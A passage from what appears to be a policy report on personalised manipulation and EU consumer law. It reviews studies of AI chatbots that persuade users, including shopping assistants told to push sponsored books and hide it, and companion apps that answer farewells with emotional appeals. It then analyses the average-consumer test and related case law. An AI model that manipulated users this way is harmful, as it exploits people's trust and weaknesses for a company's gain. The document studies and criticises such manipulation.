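The manipulative designs clearly worked on people who had time to think, but it is much less clear that the tailoring did. The matched picture added 3.8 points to the emotional message, a difference that was not statistically significant. The study could still have missed a real effect, because the researchers had planned the sample to detect effects of about six points. The data are consistent with anything from a slight loss to a gain of around ten points.

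The manipulative designs had less effect under time pressure. Bogliacino and colleagues attribute this to the many hurried participants who were already making the worse choice on the plain page, which left fewer people for a manipulative page to mislead. This explanation is more convincing than the idea that vulnerable people are harder to manipulate. The hurried group still ended up with the highest share of bad choices, so an investigator who looked only at the designs' added effect would find less to object to in the group that did worst.

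Asking participants to confirm their choice hardly helped, even when the confirmation page said that the service had used their data to prepare the offer.

The experiment is a limited test of personalisation. Even the version without a picture told people that the offer had been "prepared" just for them, so the experiment compared a claim of tailoring with the same claim plus a picture. The picture depended only on one trait and the participant's gender. The 30-second clock reproduces only one sort of vulnerability, which has little in common with debt or a gambling problem. Nearly four in ten people contradicted themselves on the plain page, so some of them may have misjudged how much they valued their privacy when they first gave a price.

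In 2025 the same team dealt with that last difficulty in a second experiment by assigning the preferences. They told 409 people in Italy how much each feature of a package was worth to them, and paid them the value of the package they chose minus its price. On the plain page, 36% chose the worse package. Hiding the data terms raised this to 79% and cut average earnings from 4.1 points to 2.9.

The team also tested a page that used a coloured button and a catchy label to promote either the better or the worse package. When it promoted the worse package, 53% of people chose that one. When it promoted the better package, only 21% chose the worse one. The technique was persuasive in both cases but harmed people only in the first, so a regulator who banned anything that changes behaviour would have banned both pages.

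### Arguing with a language model

In these studies, people prepared the tailored material in advance for broad personality types. A language model can write a new message for each reader at almost no cost. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, tested this on 1,788 people and found that messages ChatGPT tailored to a psychological profile influenced them more than messages not tailored to one.

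Conversation gives a model more chances to adapt. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people took part in debates of about ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In half the debates, the opponent also received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement on a five-point scale before and after each debate.

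GPT-4 with the six facts did best. Compared with debates between two people without such facts, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher. This figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of the personal data. GPT-4 without the data had odds 21.9% higher than a human opponent, a difference that chance could explain. Dividing one by the other isolates the data:

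1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49

So the six facts raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. This figure measures the effect of tailoring, and it was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04), with 150 debates in each of the four groups. Human opponents did no better with the same facts than without them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), a much larger study, found a far smaller effect from tailoring. About 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than one percentage point to the average change of opinion. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions, for example by telling it to supply as many facts as possible, increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more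 persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which is a reason to worry about untailored persuasion too.

Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had already found something similar for single messages in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). They had GPT-4 write arguments of about 200 words. Some were tailored to the reader's real attributes, some to attributes picked at random, and some were the best argument GPT-4 could produce for anyone. The accurately tailored arguments moved opinion by 4.8 points and the generic ones by 6.2, a difference that chance could explain. The strength of the generic message matters because tailoring looks better when compared with a weak one.

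The debate study may have found a larger effect for several reasons. The simplest is chance, since small studies produce large estimates more often than large ones do. The results also use different units, which can make the gap between a 49% rise in odds and one percentage point look larger than it is. On the debate study's five-point scale, GPT-4 with personal data shifted agreement by only about a third of a point more than a human opponent did.

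The rules of the debates may also have made personal data unusually important. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. It therefore could not present large numbers of facts, the tactic that worked best in the British study, and it had little chance to learn what the other person cared about. In those conditions, knowing in advance that the opponent was a retired conservative might help it pick its one argument. In an open conversation, people soon explain what they think and why, and any competent model can respond to that. This is also a form of tailoring, but in the trial it falls under the untailored condition. Adapting to the user may therefore still be persuasive even if personal data has only a small effect.

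In both studies, the models had details such as a person's age and politics but no record of which appeals had worked on that person before, so neither study tested a full persuasion profile. Nobody outside a company has tested one on the scale of the British study.

### Chatbots that sell

Political persuasion is also a poor guide to persuasion in shopping, because someone may have held a view on taxes for thirty years but often has no settled preference when looking for a novel. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how far a chatbot could steer that second kind of choice.

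In one experiment, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500 titles. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a shopping assistant built on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each participant, the software designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a person who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

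| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

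The last column shows the average number of books that participants correctly identified as promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The effect appeared when the researchers told the model to sell, and it was similar across all five models. Most participants did not notice the persuasion, and only 22% of those who faced the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. The warning and labels reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by less than six percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, had found much the same with pop-up warnings on political advertisements matched to viewers' personalities.

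The chatbots seldom lied. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and almost always used superlatives for it. They also added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly, which predicted success better than praise did. A shopper would find it hard to complain about this, since a lukewarm description can be accurate.

The chatbots also tailored their pitches by linking a book to something the shopper had said. They did this much more often for sponsored books, and shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book after conversations with more tailoring. The trial is strong evidence that a chatbot can sell, but the researchers did not compare chatbots with and without tailoring, so they cannot say how much of the 61% it explains. Whatever led some shoppers to tell the chatbot more, and so allowed more tailoring, may also have made them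 easier to persuade.

Salvi and colleagues' evidence on harm is mixed. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take one dollar instead. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their book about as often as everyone else. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models produced genuine conviction, because people who had merely given in should have taken the cash. But in every group more than 60% took the dollar, although the average book cost $7.40, so most participants placed little value on their choice, however they had made it. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot but hardly changed in the search group.

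The participants had little at stake, because they were not spending their own money and the software chose which books to sponsor at random, so the promoted books were no worse than the rest. A real shop would be more likely to promote whatever earned it most. The same technique could do a lot of harm if it were used to sell loans or medicines, and the experiment cannot show how many people would resist it then.

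Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, provide evidence from products already on sale. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found that the chatbot answered about two in five with an emotional appeal. It might say that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something it had been about to share, or respond as if the user needed its permission to go.

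The researchers then reproduced these replies in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, people engaged up to 14 times as much when they received the most effective replies as when they received a neutral one. That multiple starts from a very low base, because hardly anyone keeps talking after a neutral reply. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or annoyance, and did not enjoy the extra conversation more. Some tactics also made them more inclined to stop using the app altogether.

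These appeals were timed to the user's farewell and needed no knowledge of the user's personality. Software can easily recognise a farewell, and it comes when a person is trying to be polite. Trials that define tailoring as the use of age or personality would miss tailoring by timing, although timing may be among the cheapest things for a company to personalise.

### Small averages and serious harm

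Where researchers have isolated the contribution of personal data, it has usually been modest or uncertain. It would be a mistake to conclude that it does little harm, because all these figures are averages. The average effect of tailoring is the sum, over every group of people, of that group's share of the population multiplied by the effect on it:

average effect = (share₁ × effect₁) + (share₂ × effect₂) + …

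Suppose that a lender offers an expensive loan to 100,000 customers, and that tailoring the offer raises acceptance from 5% to 6%. Perhaps everyone became slightly more willing. Or perhaps 2,000 customers who had run out of money before payday went from 5% to 55%, and nobody else changed at all:

2% × 50 points = 1 point

The lender makes 1,000 extra loans in both cases, an average effect of one percentage point. In the first case, many of the borrowers can afford the loans. In the second, all the extra loans go to people who were already in trouble, and if each loses €2,000 in interest and fees, their losses total €2 million.

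A typical academic trial would probably miss the effect. Reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 8,000 people in each group, and the Commission's experiment had fewer than 500 for each combination of page and time limit. Even a trial with 8,000 per group would include only about 160 of the customers who were short of money, and the researchers would have to know to look for them.

Regulators might well misjudge who is most vulnerable to manipulation. In *Testing for Manipulation*, an earlier version of their analysis, Bogliacino and colleagues checked whether the Commission's manipulative designs affected some personalities more than others. Patient people were more affected than impatient ones, and only participants with very little trust in others seemed immune. These correlations come from small subgroups and may not hold up, but a regulator would be unlikely to have guessed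 them.

Ordinary designs catch some people more often than others. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Review of Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* (2024) reports that 26% of people had taken out a subscription by accident, compared with 46% of people with mental health problems. A page that is the same for everyone can evidently produce a gap like that. Tailoring could widen the gap if a system learned to use such pages mainly on the people who fall for them, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to target the 2% of its users who were susceptible.

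Experiments may also understate how much tailoring helps companies, because researchers assign tailored messages at random, including to people on whom they have no effect. A company with an uplift model can send them only to people it is likely to sway, and the average gain among those people could be much larger than in any trial. But published trials may exaggerate the effect, since journals prefer striking results and study participants pay more attention than people scrolling on their phones. It is hard to say which error is bigger.

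### What companies know and don't publish

Large companies could already answer much of this. They have enough customers to compare the effects of no message, a generic message and a tailored message, even within small groups, and they can see from their records who later asked for a refund. The Behavioural Insights Team notes that much of the knowledge from online experiments stays with private companies.

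Some of the reasons are commercial. A company that published which appeals work on which customers would give its competitors valuable information. According to *A/B Testing Caution*, advertising platforms also have little incentive to help outsiders separate the effect of an advertisement from the effect of the platform's targeting. A seller that discovered the targeting had no effect might stop paying for it.

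Publishing test results can also be risky for a company. When Facebook researchers described an experiment on users' moods in 2014, the public was furious. Amazon's own tests helped the FTC in the Prime case. A test showing that a design works mainly on confused or desperate customers would be more damaging, because it would show that the company knew this. Companies therefore have a reason to keep such results secret, and perhaps not to run the analysis at all.

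The companies that do publish results tend to report the measure they were trying to increase. Duolingo's paper on its reminders reported the rise in daily users but did not examine whether people were glad to have been reminded.

Giving outsiders the data would be a poor substitute for giving them the experiments. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, a summary by the Marketing Science Institute, describes 15 American advertising experiments at Facebook, a rare set that researchers were able to publish. The researchers compared the true effects with the estimates an analyst would have reached from detailed user records without random assignment. The usual statistical methods overestimated the advertisements' effects, and in half of the studies they got the percentage increase in purchases wrong by a factor of three.

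## The average consumer as the measure of harm

In the loan example above, a one-point rise in acceptance could come from mildly persuading everyone or seriously exploiting a few people. EU courts face the same ambiguity because, under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), they judge most practices by their likely effect on an average person. How far the directive covers personalised manipulation therefore depends largely on who counts as the average person.

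### Three yardsticks

The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) sets a general test based on the average consumer, with exceptions for targeted groups and vulnerable groups.

Under the average-consumer test, courts ask how a practice is likely to affect the average consumer "whom it reaches or to whom it is addressed". They expect this person to be reasonably well informed and careful, and they also take account of social, cultural and linguistic factors.

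When a trader directs a practice at a particular group, courts apply the targeted-group test and consider the average member of that group. This can raise the standard as well as lower it. For example, a telescope advertisement in an astronomy magazine reaches people who know what an aperture is. The directive's preamble gives children as its example, and regulators have used the directive to protect them. In 2024 the Dutch consumer authority, ACM, fined Epic Games €1.1 million, partly because countdown clocks in the shop of its game Fortnite put pressure on children. Epic disputed the decision.

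The vulnerable-group test can cover a practice aimed at everybody. It applies when the practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group, whose members are particularly vulnerable because of their "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The trader must also have been able to foresee this. Courts then judge the practice by the average member of that group. An advertisement disguised as a virus warning, for instance, might fool few people in their thirties but many in their eighties.

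Whichever person the court has in mind, it must find a material distortion. Under the directive, the practice must appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and it must cause a decision that the consumer would not otherwise have taken. Uplift corresponds only to the second requirement. Telling customers that the shop delivers to their town may change their decisions without impairing their ability to make informed ones.

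According to the preamble, the average consumer test is "not a statistical test", and judges must use their own judgement to work out the typical reaction. This goes back to the test's origins in disputes about trade between member states. Mocanu and Sibony (2023), in *EU consumer law meets digital twins*, explain that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) needed a way to decide which national consumer rules could justify restricting imports. A rule that was necessary only to protect careless shoppers did not qualify. The court therefore first used the careful shopper as a reason to strike down consumer protection, and legislators later used the same figure to set how much protection people get.

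Mocanu and Sibony call the average consumer test a shield against evidence. In *Gut Springenheide*, a 1998 dispute about claims on egg boxes, the CJEU noted that it had decided earlier cases of this kind without an expert's report or an opinion poll. But the same judgment allowed national courts to commission a poll when they found a case particularly difficult.

### One tactic, shown to everyone or to a few

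Suppose that an online shop has 100,000 users and that 4% of them are susceptible to a certain sales tactic. It raises their chance of making a purchase they later regret by 20 percentage points. The other 96,000 users don't react to it at all. If the shop shows the tactic to everyone, the average rise is:

4% × 20 points = 0.8 points

If the shop's software has learned who is susceptible, it can show the tactic only to those 4,000 people. The table compares these two versions with a more realistic one in which the software makes mistakes and picks 8,000 users, of whom 3,000 are susceptible.

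| | Shown to everyone | Perfect targeting | Imperfect targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who see the tactic | 100,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Susceptible people among them | 4% | 100% | 37.5% |
| Average rise in regretted purchases | 0.8 points | 20 points | 7.5 points |
| Extra regretted purchases | 800 | 800 | 600 |

Perfect targeting does no more harm than showing the tactic to everyone, since the same 4,000 people see it either way, but the law may treat the two very differently.

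When the shop shows the tactic to everyone, the average-consumer test probably favours the shop, because the typical user doesn't react. The targeted-group test doesn't apply, so a regulator would have to rely on the vulnerable-group test. The regulator's chances would then depend on who the 4,000 are. If they are mostly over eighty, it has a good case. If they are instead people who sleep badly, have recently moved house and shop on their phones, a judge would have trouble calling them a clearly identifiable group, and "credulity" is the only item on the directive's list that might describe them. The shop could also argue that nobody would have foreseen the effect on such people.

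There is a good argument that existing law already covers the shop if its targeting is perfect. By choosing who sees the tactic, the shop has directed it at a particular group, and the average member of that group is susceptible. On this reading, more accurate targeting of susceptible people weakens a company's defence. The wording of the targeted-group test doesn't limit it to the old, the young or the ill, or require the shop to have foreseen the effect. It also shouldn't matter that software drew up the list, because the directive lets courts stop an unfair practice without proof of intention or negligence.

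Duivenvoorde (2023), in *Consumer Protection in the Age of Personalised Marketing*, doubts that the average-consumer test suits personalised marketing. In his view, legislators designed the directive for mass marketing, for which an average consumer made sense. The exceptions for groups, he argues, essentially require a specific group whose members share characteristics that set them apart from the average consumer. Companies seldom target people that way. They may combine several demographic traits with past searches, and the people who match may have little else in common. When a company personalises its marketing for each individual, there may be no group at all.

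The word "uniform" is Duivenvoorde's and doesn't appear in the directive's provisions on groups. But he has identified a practical difficulty, because a judge who must imagine the average member of a group needs to know what its members are like. Most judges can picture a child, but it is much harder to picture the average member of a list of 4,000 people whom an algorithm grouped because long strings of numbers about them were similar.

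The regulator could answer that these people share a relevant trait, which is that they respond to the tactic. This accurately describes what the shop did, even though it sounds circular to define the group as the people whom the tactic manipulates. It seems odd to excuse the shop because it chose its targets by their weakness instead of by their age.

Courts have little case law to help them choose between these readings. Bouwman (2025), in *Not all consumers are the same*, concludes that both exceptions have mattered very little in practice because their conditions are so strict.

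Imperfect targeting is even harder to judge. Of the 8,000 people who see the tactic, 5,000 don't react, so a judge who looks for the typical reaction could clear the shop. A judge who looked at the whole group would see a rise of 7.5 percentage points and 600 bad purchases. Because the test is not statistical, the directive gives no threshold at which a group's average member becomes susceptible. This matters because real systems make many mistakes, and a company could even defend itself by pointing out how many of the people it targeted were unharmed.

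The extreme case is a chatbot that writes a separate sales pitch for each customer. A court could treat that customer as a group of one, but that would mean judging the pitch by its effect on one particular person, which the CJEU has resisted doing. Bouwman describes a case involving the Polish lender mBank in which the borrower worked for the bank and knew all about the loan. The court refused to take this knowledge into account because the average consumer is an objective standard. This helped the borrower, who got the same protection as someone who knew less. The same principle is likely to work against someone with an unusual weakness.

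The directive comes closest to considering the individual consumer in its rules on aggressive practices. In deciding whether a trader used undue influence, courts must consider whether the trader exploited a specific misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. An undertaker who pressed an expensive coffin on a newly widowed customer would be an obvious example. But the trader must be aware of the misfortune. A company whose software has merely learned that people with certain browsing patterns buy more could say it knew nothing about anyone's bereavement. Even if the trader was aware, the court must still decide whether the practice would significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice. A problem gambler who sued Sky Betting and Gaming in England over its marketing relied on data protection law instead.

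### Vulnerability without categories

Duivenvoorde also objects that the directive ties vulnerability to fixed categories such as age, although almost anybody can be vulnerable at some point. One of his examples is a person who needs a taxi when their phone is about to die. That person might fit none of the directive's categories and might no longer be vulnerable an hour later. An Uber researcher said in 2016 that customers with low phone batteries accept higher fares more readily, though the company said it did not use battery levels to set prices.

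Natali Helberger and colleagues developed this idea into a theory of digital vulnerability in 2021. They argue that everyone is vulnerable online because of the imbalance of power between consumers and the companies that observe them and design the places where they shop. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (Busch, Fletcher and Ledger, 2026) summarises three features of vulnerability that recur in this literature. Vulnerability is relational, meaning that it depends on a consumer's dealings with a particular company. It is architectural, because the design of a service can create it. It also grows as people lose their privacy, since a company can more easily exploit a weakness it knows about.

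On this account, the same person could be vulnerable to a shop that has tracked them for ten years but not to one they have never visited. An investigator would therefore start with the company's system and ask what it records, what it is optimised to increase and whom it treats differently. This is a sensible way to look for the kind of exploitation that emerged in the chatbot experiment by Williams and colleagues.

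The evidence in the previous section partly supports the theory. The Commission's experiment suggests that common assumptions about who is vulnerable can be wrong. But some groups, such as people with mental health problems, fall for ordinary designs more often than others. If the law stopped singling out groups altogether, regulators might lose a useful reason to give these people priority.

The more serious objection is that the theory is more useful for deciding where to look for exploitation than for deciding a case. Busch and colleagues agree that it is becoming harder to separate average from vulnerable consumers, but they argue that the category of vulnerable consumer would lose its legal meaning if it included everyone online. A court that accepted everyone's vulnerability would still have to decide whether a particular reminder exploited a consumer or merely reminded them of something.

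Mocanu and Sibony borrow the term "digital twin" from engineering, where it means a virtual copy of an object or system, kept up to date with live data. They argue that companies build similar copies of their customers, including persuasion profiles. These copies are imperfect. People who move to another country, for instance, often keep seeing advertisements meant for their old address. Even so, a company may have a detailed and fairly recent picture of the person it is selling to, while a judge has only a general idea of a sensible shopper.

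This gap between what companies and courts know about consumers is likely to last. A company earns more if it understands its customers better, so it pays for data and software. Courts have no such financial incentive, and an expert report can easily cost more than the purchase in dispute. Claimants may also fear having to pay for the expert if they lose.

The law does not necessarily need its own models of individual consumers. Mocanu and Sibony acknowledge that law need not copy the market it regulates, and that a standard tailored to each individual would no longer be a common standard for the whole EU. Many good rules, such as speed limits and the ban on false countdown clocks, work without a model of each driver or shopper. The gap in knowledge about individuals becomes a problem when the outcome of a case depends on predicting how people will react, because one side can predict this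 far better than the other.

One remedy is to use evidence to write more fixed rules, like speed limits. Mocanu and Sibony suggest that research on harmful personalisation could lead to new entries on the directive's blacklist, or to presumptions about what misleads people. Another remedy is to give the court the company's predictions. If a regulator obtained the shop's estimates of how the 4,000 would respond, the judge would no longer have to imagine the group's average member. A later section explains why these estimates are difficult to obtain.

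### A single customer and a biased one

The CJEU has accepted in one ruling that the directive can protect a single person, and in another that the average consumer makes mistakes. Its critics sometimes suggest that it has accepted less than this.

In the CJEU's *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), a Mr Szabó wanted to leave the cable company UPC in Hungary. He asked which period his latest annual bill covered, so that he could end the contract on the last day he had paid for. UPC told him that the period ran until 10 February 2011, but it actually ended in January. He cancelled with effect from the wrong date and received a further bill for 5,243 forints, although he had also paid a new provider for the same weeks. The consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints. A Budapest court overturned the fine, reasoning that one clerical error affecting one customer could not be a commercial "practice".

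The CJEU disagreed. It ruled that false information can be a misleading practice even if it "concerned only one single consumer", as quoted in IPPT's *Communication of erroneous information to only one single consumer*. The directive defines a commercial practice as any act, omission or communication by a trader that is directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, and this covers after-sales service. A regulator also does not have to show separately that a misleading trader fell short of professional diligence.

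So a company can't escape the directive by showing a message to only one person. Duivenvoorde accepts this and cites *UPC* himself. But UPC gave Mr Szabó a wrong date that almost anyone in his place would have relied on, so the court did not have to decide how to judge a message that misled him and nobody else. Personalised manipulation usually raises that harder question.

The ruling on mistakes came in November 2024, in a case about the Italian lender Compass Banca. When customers signed for a personal loan, the bank also offered them optional insurance, some of it against risks unrelated to the loan. The Italian competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, believed that the presentation led people to see the two products as inseparable, an effect of what psychologists call framing. It wanted the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. The bank refused, and in 2019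 the authority fined it €4.7 million for an aggressive practice.

Compass Banca appealed, and Italy's highest administrative court asked the CJEU whether the average consumer was *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks, or someone with the limits that behavioural research has found in real people. Davola (2025), in *Towards the “real” consumer*, notes that such research rarely finds consumers as circumspect as the law assumes.

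Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) explain in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca* that the CJEU stressed the word "reasonably" in describing the average consumer. A reasonably well-informed person knows what people in general can be presumed to know, and doesn't have to discover what the trader should have disclosed. A reasonably observant person can still have cognitive biases, and courts may take these into account.

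The court added that it must be "duly established" that, in the specific situation, a practice would materially distort the behaviour of a reasonably observant person. The mere risk that the practice will trigger a bias is not enough. It also found that framing does not in itself amount to the pressure that makes a practice aggressive, though it can still be misleading. The court left the final assessment to the Italian courts.

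Commentators disagree about how much has changed. Poznański, in *The bounded rationality of the average consumer*, thinks the ruling allows courts to construct the average consumer differently, but also criticises it. Hinrichs and De Hert call it a very cautious adaptation with a rather high threshold of proof, and expect national courts to apply it differently. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the judgment, says the court wanted to keep both the good and the bad parts of the existing test. It also warns against making the test purely empirical, even with the help of AI, because judges are ultimately deciding how much protection consumers should have.

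The ruling is useful against manipulative designs that everyone sees. If a company objects that a careful customer would have noticed, a regulator can now answer by showing that careful customers often don't, as the Commission's experiment did for hidden data terms.

The ruling offers much less protection to the shop's 4,000 susceptible users. The CJEU accepted biases that affect a reasonably observant person, but the tactic has no effect on 96% of users. A weakness that few people share remains outside the average-consumer test, even if scientists have documented it well.

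The judgment may still help where the weakness comes from a person's situation. When it discussed whether Compass Banca had misled its customers, the court pointed out that people who apply for a loan are normally in need, that the contracts were complex and that there was little time to decide. It still had an average consumer in mind, but one in that situation. A court could do the same where a shop uses a tactic on people only when they have just run out of money. If most people would give in under those conditions, the practice would fail the test, even if they would resist it when they had money.

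This approach works for passing states but not for lasting traits. If the 4,000 have always been unusually impulsive, putting a more careful person in their situation won't reveal the harm. There is also no obvious place to stop adding details. A court might well accept that the average consumer is short of money, but it is less likely to accept that she is also recently divorced, awake at 3 a.m. and fond of horoscopes, although a system could hold all of that information.

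### Whether to change the test

The Commission's own 2024 review of consumer law, which Busch and colleagues quote, found a growing mismatch between the average consumer standard and how consumers actually behave online, and said that this "undermines the effectiveness of EU consumer law".

Busch and colleagues nevertheless see no need for a fundamental revision. They wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include companies with a direct interest in the outcome. Apple, Snapchat, Temu, Tencent and TikTok were among those that gave the project support or input. The researchers state that they worked independently and that the companies are not responsible for the conclusions.

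They argue that *Compass Banca* shows the average-consumer test is flexible enough to take account of behavioural findings and the consumer's situation. They would write the recent case law into the preamble of a new act and have courts consider digital vulnerability when applying that test. They also want the law to confirm that vulnerability can be temporary and to keep special protection for children. Newer legal texts already contain experiments with wider wording on vulnerability.

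The same report recommends banning personalised advertising that exploits a consumer's specific vulnerabilities, including short-lived emotional states. Several of the companies that supported the work sell advertising and could lose money from such a ban, which is a reason to doubt that the report simply reflects its backers' interests. The recommendation also suggests that even people who are content with the average consumer standard don't expect it to deal with targeted exploitation by itself. A court applying the ban would consider the weakness of the consumer the company targeted, however unusual that weakness was.

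As worded, their ban covers only advertising, so it would not clearly apply to a cancellation process that gets longer for people who tend to give up, like the one Amazon staff considered for Prime. Such cases would still depend on the general tests.

Duivenvoorde wants to redesign the directive as a whole, so that courts can assess both mass and personalised marketing. He thinks that smaller changes, such as requiring companies to audit their algorithms or prove that their practices are fair, would leave the unsuitable benchmarks in place. His argument is persuasive for traits that few people share, but less so for the situations consumers are in, because *Compass Banca*, decided the year after he wrote, gives courts more room there than he assumed.

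Others would keep the average consumer test but assume a less capable consumer. *Bringing Down the Average* (2019), which discusses both American and European law, urges judges to imagine someone less sophisticated than they do now, and in particular less sophisticated than themselves. It also urges them to consider biases, the situation, and how much the people concerned typically know about money. This would help with confusing pages that mislead many ordinary people.

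To protect the 4,000 with a lower standard, however, a court would have to assume that the average user is as susceptible as the most susceptible 4%. The shop would then have to treat all its customers that way, and a lot of harmless advertising would become unlawful. The targeted-group test would affect much less harmless advertising, because it restricts only what the shop shows to the people it selected.

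### The American version

In the United States, the equivalent of the average consumer is the reasonable consumer. Under the FTC's 1983 Policy Statement on Deception, when a seller targets a specific audience, the agency considers how the practice affects a reasonable member of that audience. Its example is a company that markets a cure to terminally ill people, who may be particularly susceptible to exaggerated claims. The agency judges a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by its effect on a reasonable doctor.

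This FTC rule resembles the EU's targeted-group test and raises the same problem of how to define an audience that software has assembled. Another FTC rule suits imperfect targeting better. A practice can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most people see through it. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a finding against the tyre maker Firestone on the basis that its advertisement might have misled 10 or 15% of the public.

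If the shop's tactic were deceptive, the 4% who fell for it when everyone saw it might be too few to count as a significant minority. The 37.5% who fell for it in the imperfectly targeted group would count by any ordinary standard, if a court considered them reasonable. A European judge who looked for the typical reaction could reach the opposite result on the same numbers.

The rule on deception does not cover a tactic that exploits a weakness without misleading anyone. The FTC would then have to show unfairness, which requires an injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. This test does not depend on how the tactic affects an average consumer, so the 800 regretted purchases count as the same injury whether the shop showed its tactic to 4,000 people or to 100,000. The FTC has long accepted that small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury. In its 1980 statement on unfairness,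 the agency also said the rule could cover undue influence over highly susceptible buyers.

The shop would probably argue that people could have avoided the injury by ignoring the tactic, as 96% of users did. That argument is fairly strong if everyone saw the tactic, but much weaker if the shop targeted the other 4% because they would not ignore it.

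## Feeds that take time instead of money

The shop and the lender in the previous sections made money when a customer bought or borrowed something. A social media company can offer its feed for free and still earn a great deal from each user by selling advertisers the spaces between posts. Its income rises with the time people spend scrolling. If the software detects that one user can't stop watching videos about dieting, the company profits from that weakness without selling the user anything.

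The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not fit this business well, because its general tests depend on whether a practice distorts a transactional decision. The directive defines this as a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy a product, pay for it, keep it or dispose of it, or about exercising a contractual right. Choosing to watch one more video is not obviously a decision of this kind. British law uses much the same test, as the Competition and Markets Authority explains in its *Unfair commercial practices guidance*.

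Even if it is, each decision is tiny. Suppose that the user of a video app decides after every 30-second clip whether to watch another, and carries on 98% of the time. The average session then contains:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.98) = 50 clips

If a user watches 30-second clips and has a 98% chance of carrying on after each one, the average session lasts 50 clips, or 25 minutes. If better-chosen clips raise that chance to 98.5%, the average session grows to about 67 clips, or 33 minutes. The user stays a third longer, although the chance of carrying on after each clip has risen by only half a percentage point. A court would find almost no distortion if it looked at a single swipe and a large one if it looked at the whole session, but the user may never have made a decision about the session as a whole.

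### Scrolling as a transactional decision

The CJEU had already widened the definition of a transactional decision slightly in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013). An Italian supermarket had advertised a discounted laptop, but a customer could not find it in the shop. The court held that the term includes decisions directly related to buying something, such as the decision to enter the shop.

The European Commission went further in its December 2021 guidance on the directive. The guidance treats capturing people's attention as a commercial practice. It lists transactional decisions that can result, including continuing to use a service (for example, by scrolling through a feed), viewing an advertisement and clicking on a link.

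This has some logic, because a person who keeps scrolling sees more advertisements, which is how the service makes money. But the supermarket's customers were on their way to buy a laptop, whereas somebody can scroll for years without buying anything. The guidance largely drops the connection with a purchase, and only the CJEU can settle whether the directive allows that. As the law firm Wiggin (2022) pointed out, the guidance was new but the law was not, so a national judge is free to disagree with the guidance.

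The doubt discourages people from bringing cases. In its *ELI Response to the European Commission's Public Consultation on Digital Fairness*, the European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, blames unclear law for a "massive chilling effect" on enforcement against manipulative design, since anyone who sues and loses may have to pay the other side's costs. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), the consumer federation BEUC also complains of gaps and uncertainty in the law. It cites the Commission's estimate that unfair practices online cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. That estimate measures financial harm, so it doesn't show how many hours people wish they had spent differently.

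*Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* (2024) defends the broad reading, arguing that designs that keep people online longer than they would otherwise stay meet the transactional decision test, and that courts should treat them as aggressive practices. If that argument fails, it proposes relying on the general clause about professional diligence.

On the broad reading, scrolling counts as a transactional decision, so anything that improves a feed, such as a funnier video, changes such a decision. A regulator would therefore still have to show what was wrong with the influence.

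Busch and colleagues, whose project TikTok and Snapchat supported, prefer a new rule to a refined directive. The rule would cover features that are persuasive, aim mainly at engagement and create a risk of overuse or compulsive habits. Companies using such features would have to provide effective controls and protective defaults. The Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act includes an off-switch duty, which a later section examines.

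### What ranking does to time and satisfaction

The best-known test of how much time a ranked feed adds took place around the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess and colleagues, some of them researchers at Meta, published it in 2023. For three months, some consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while others kept the usual ranked one. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

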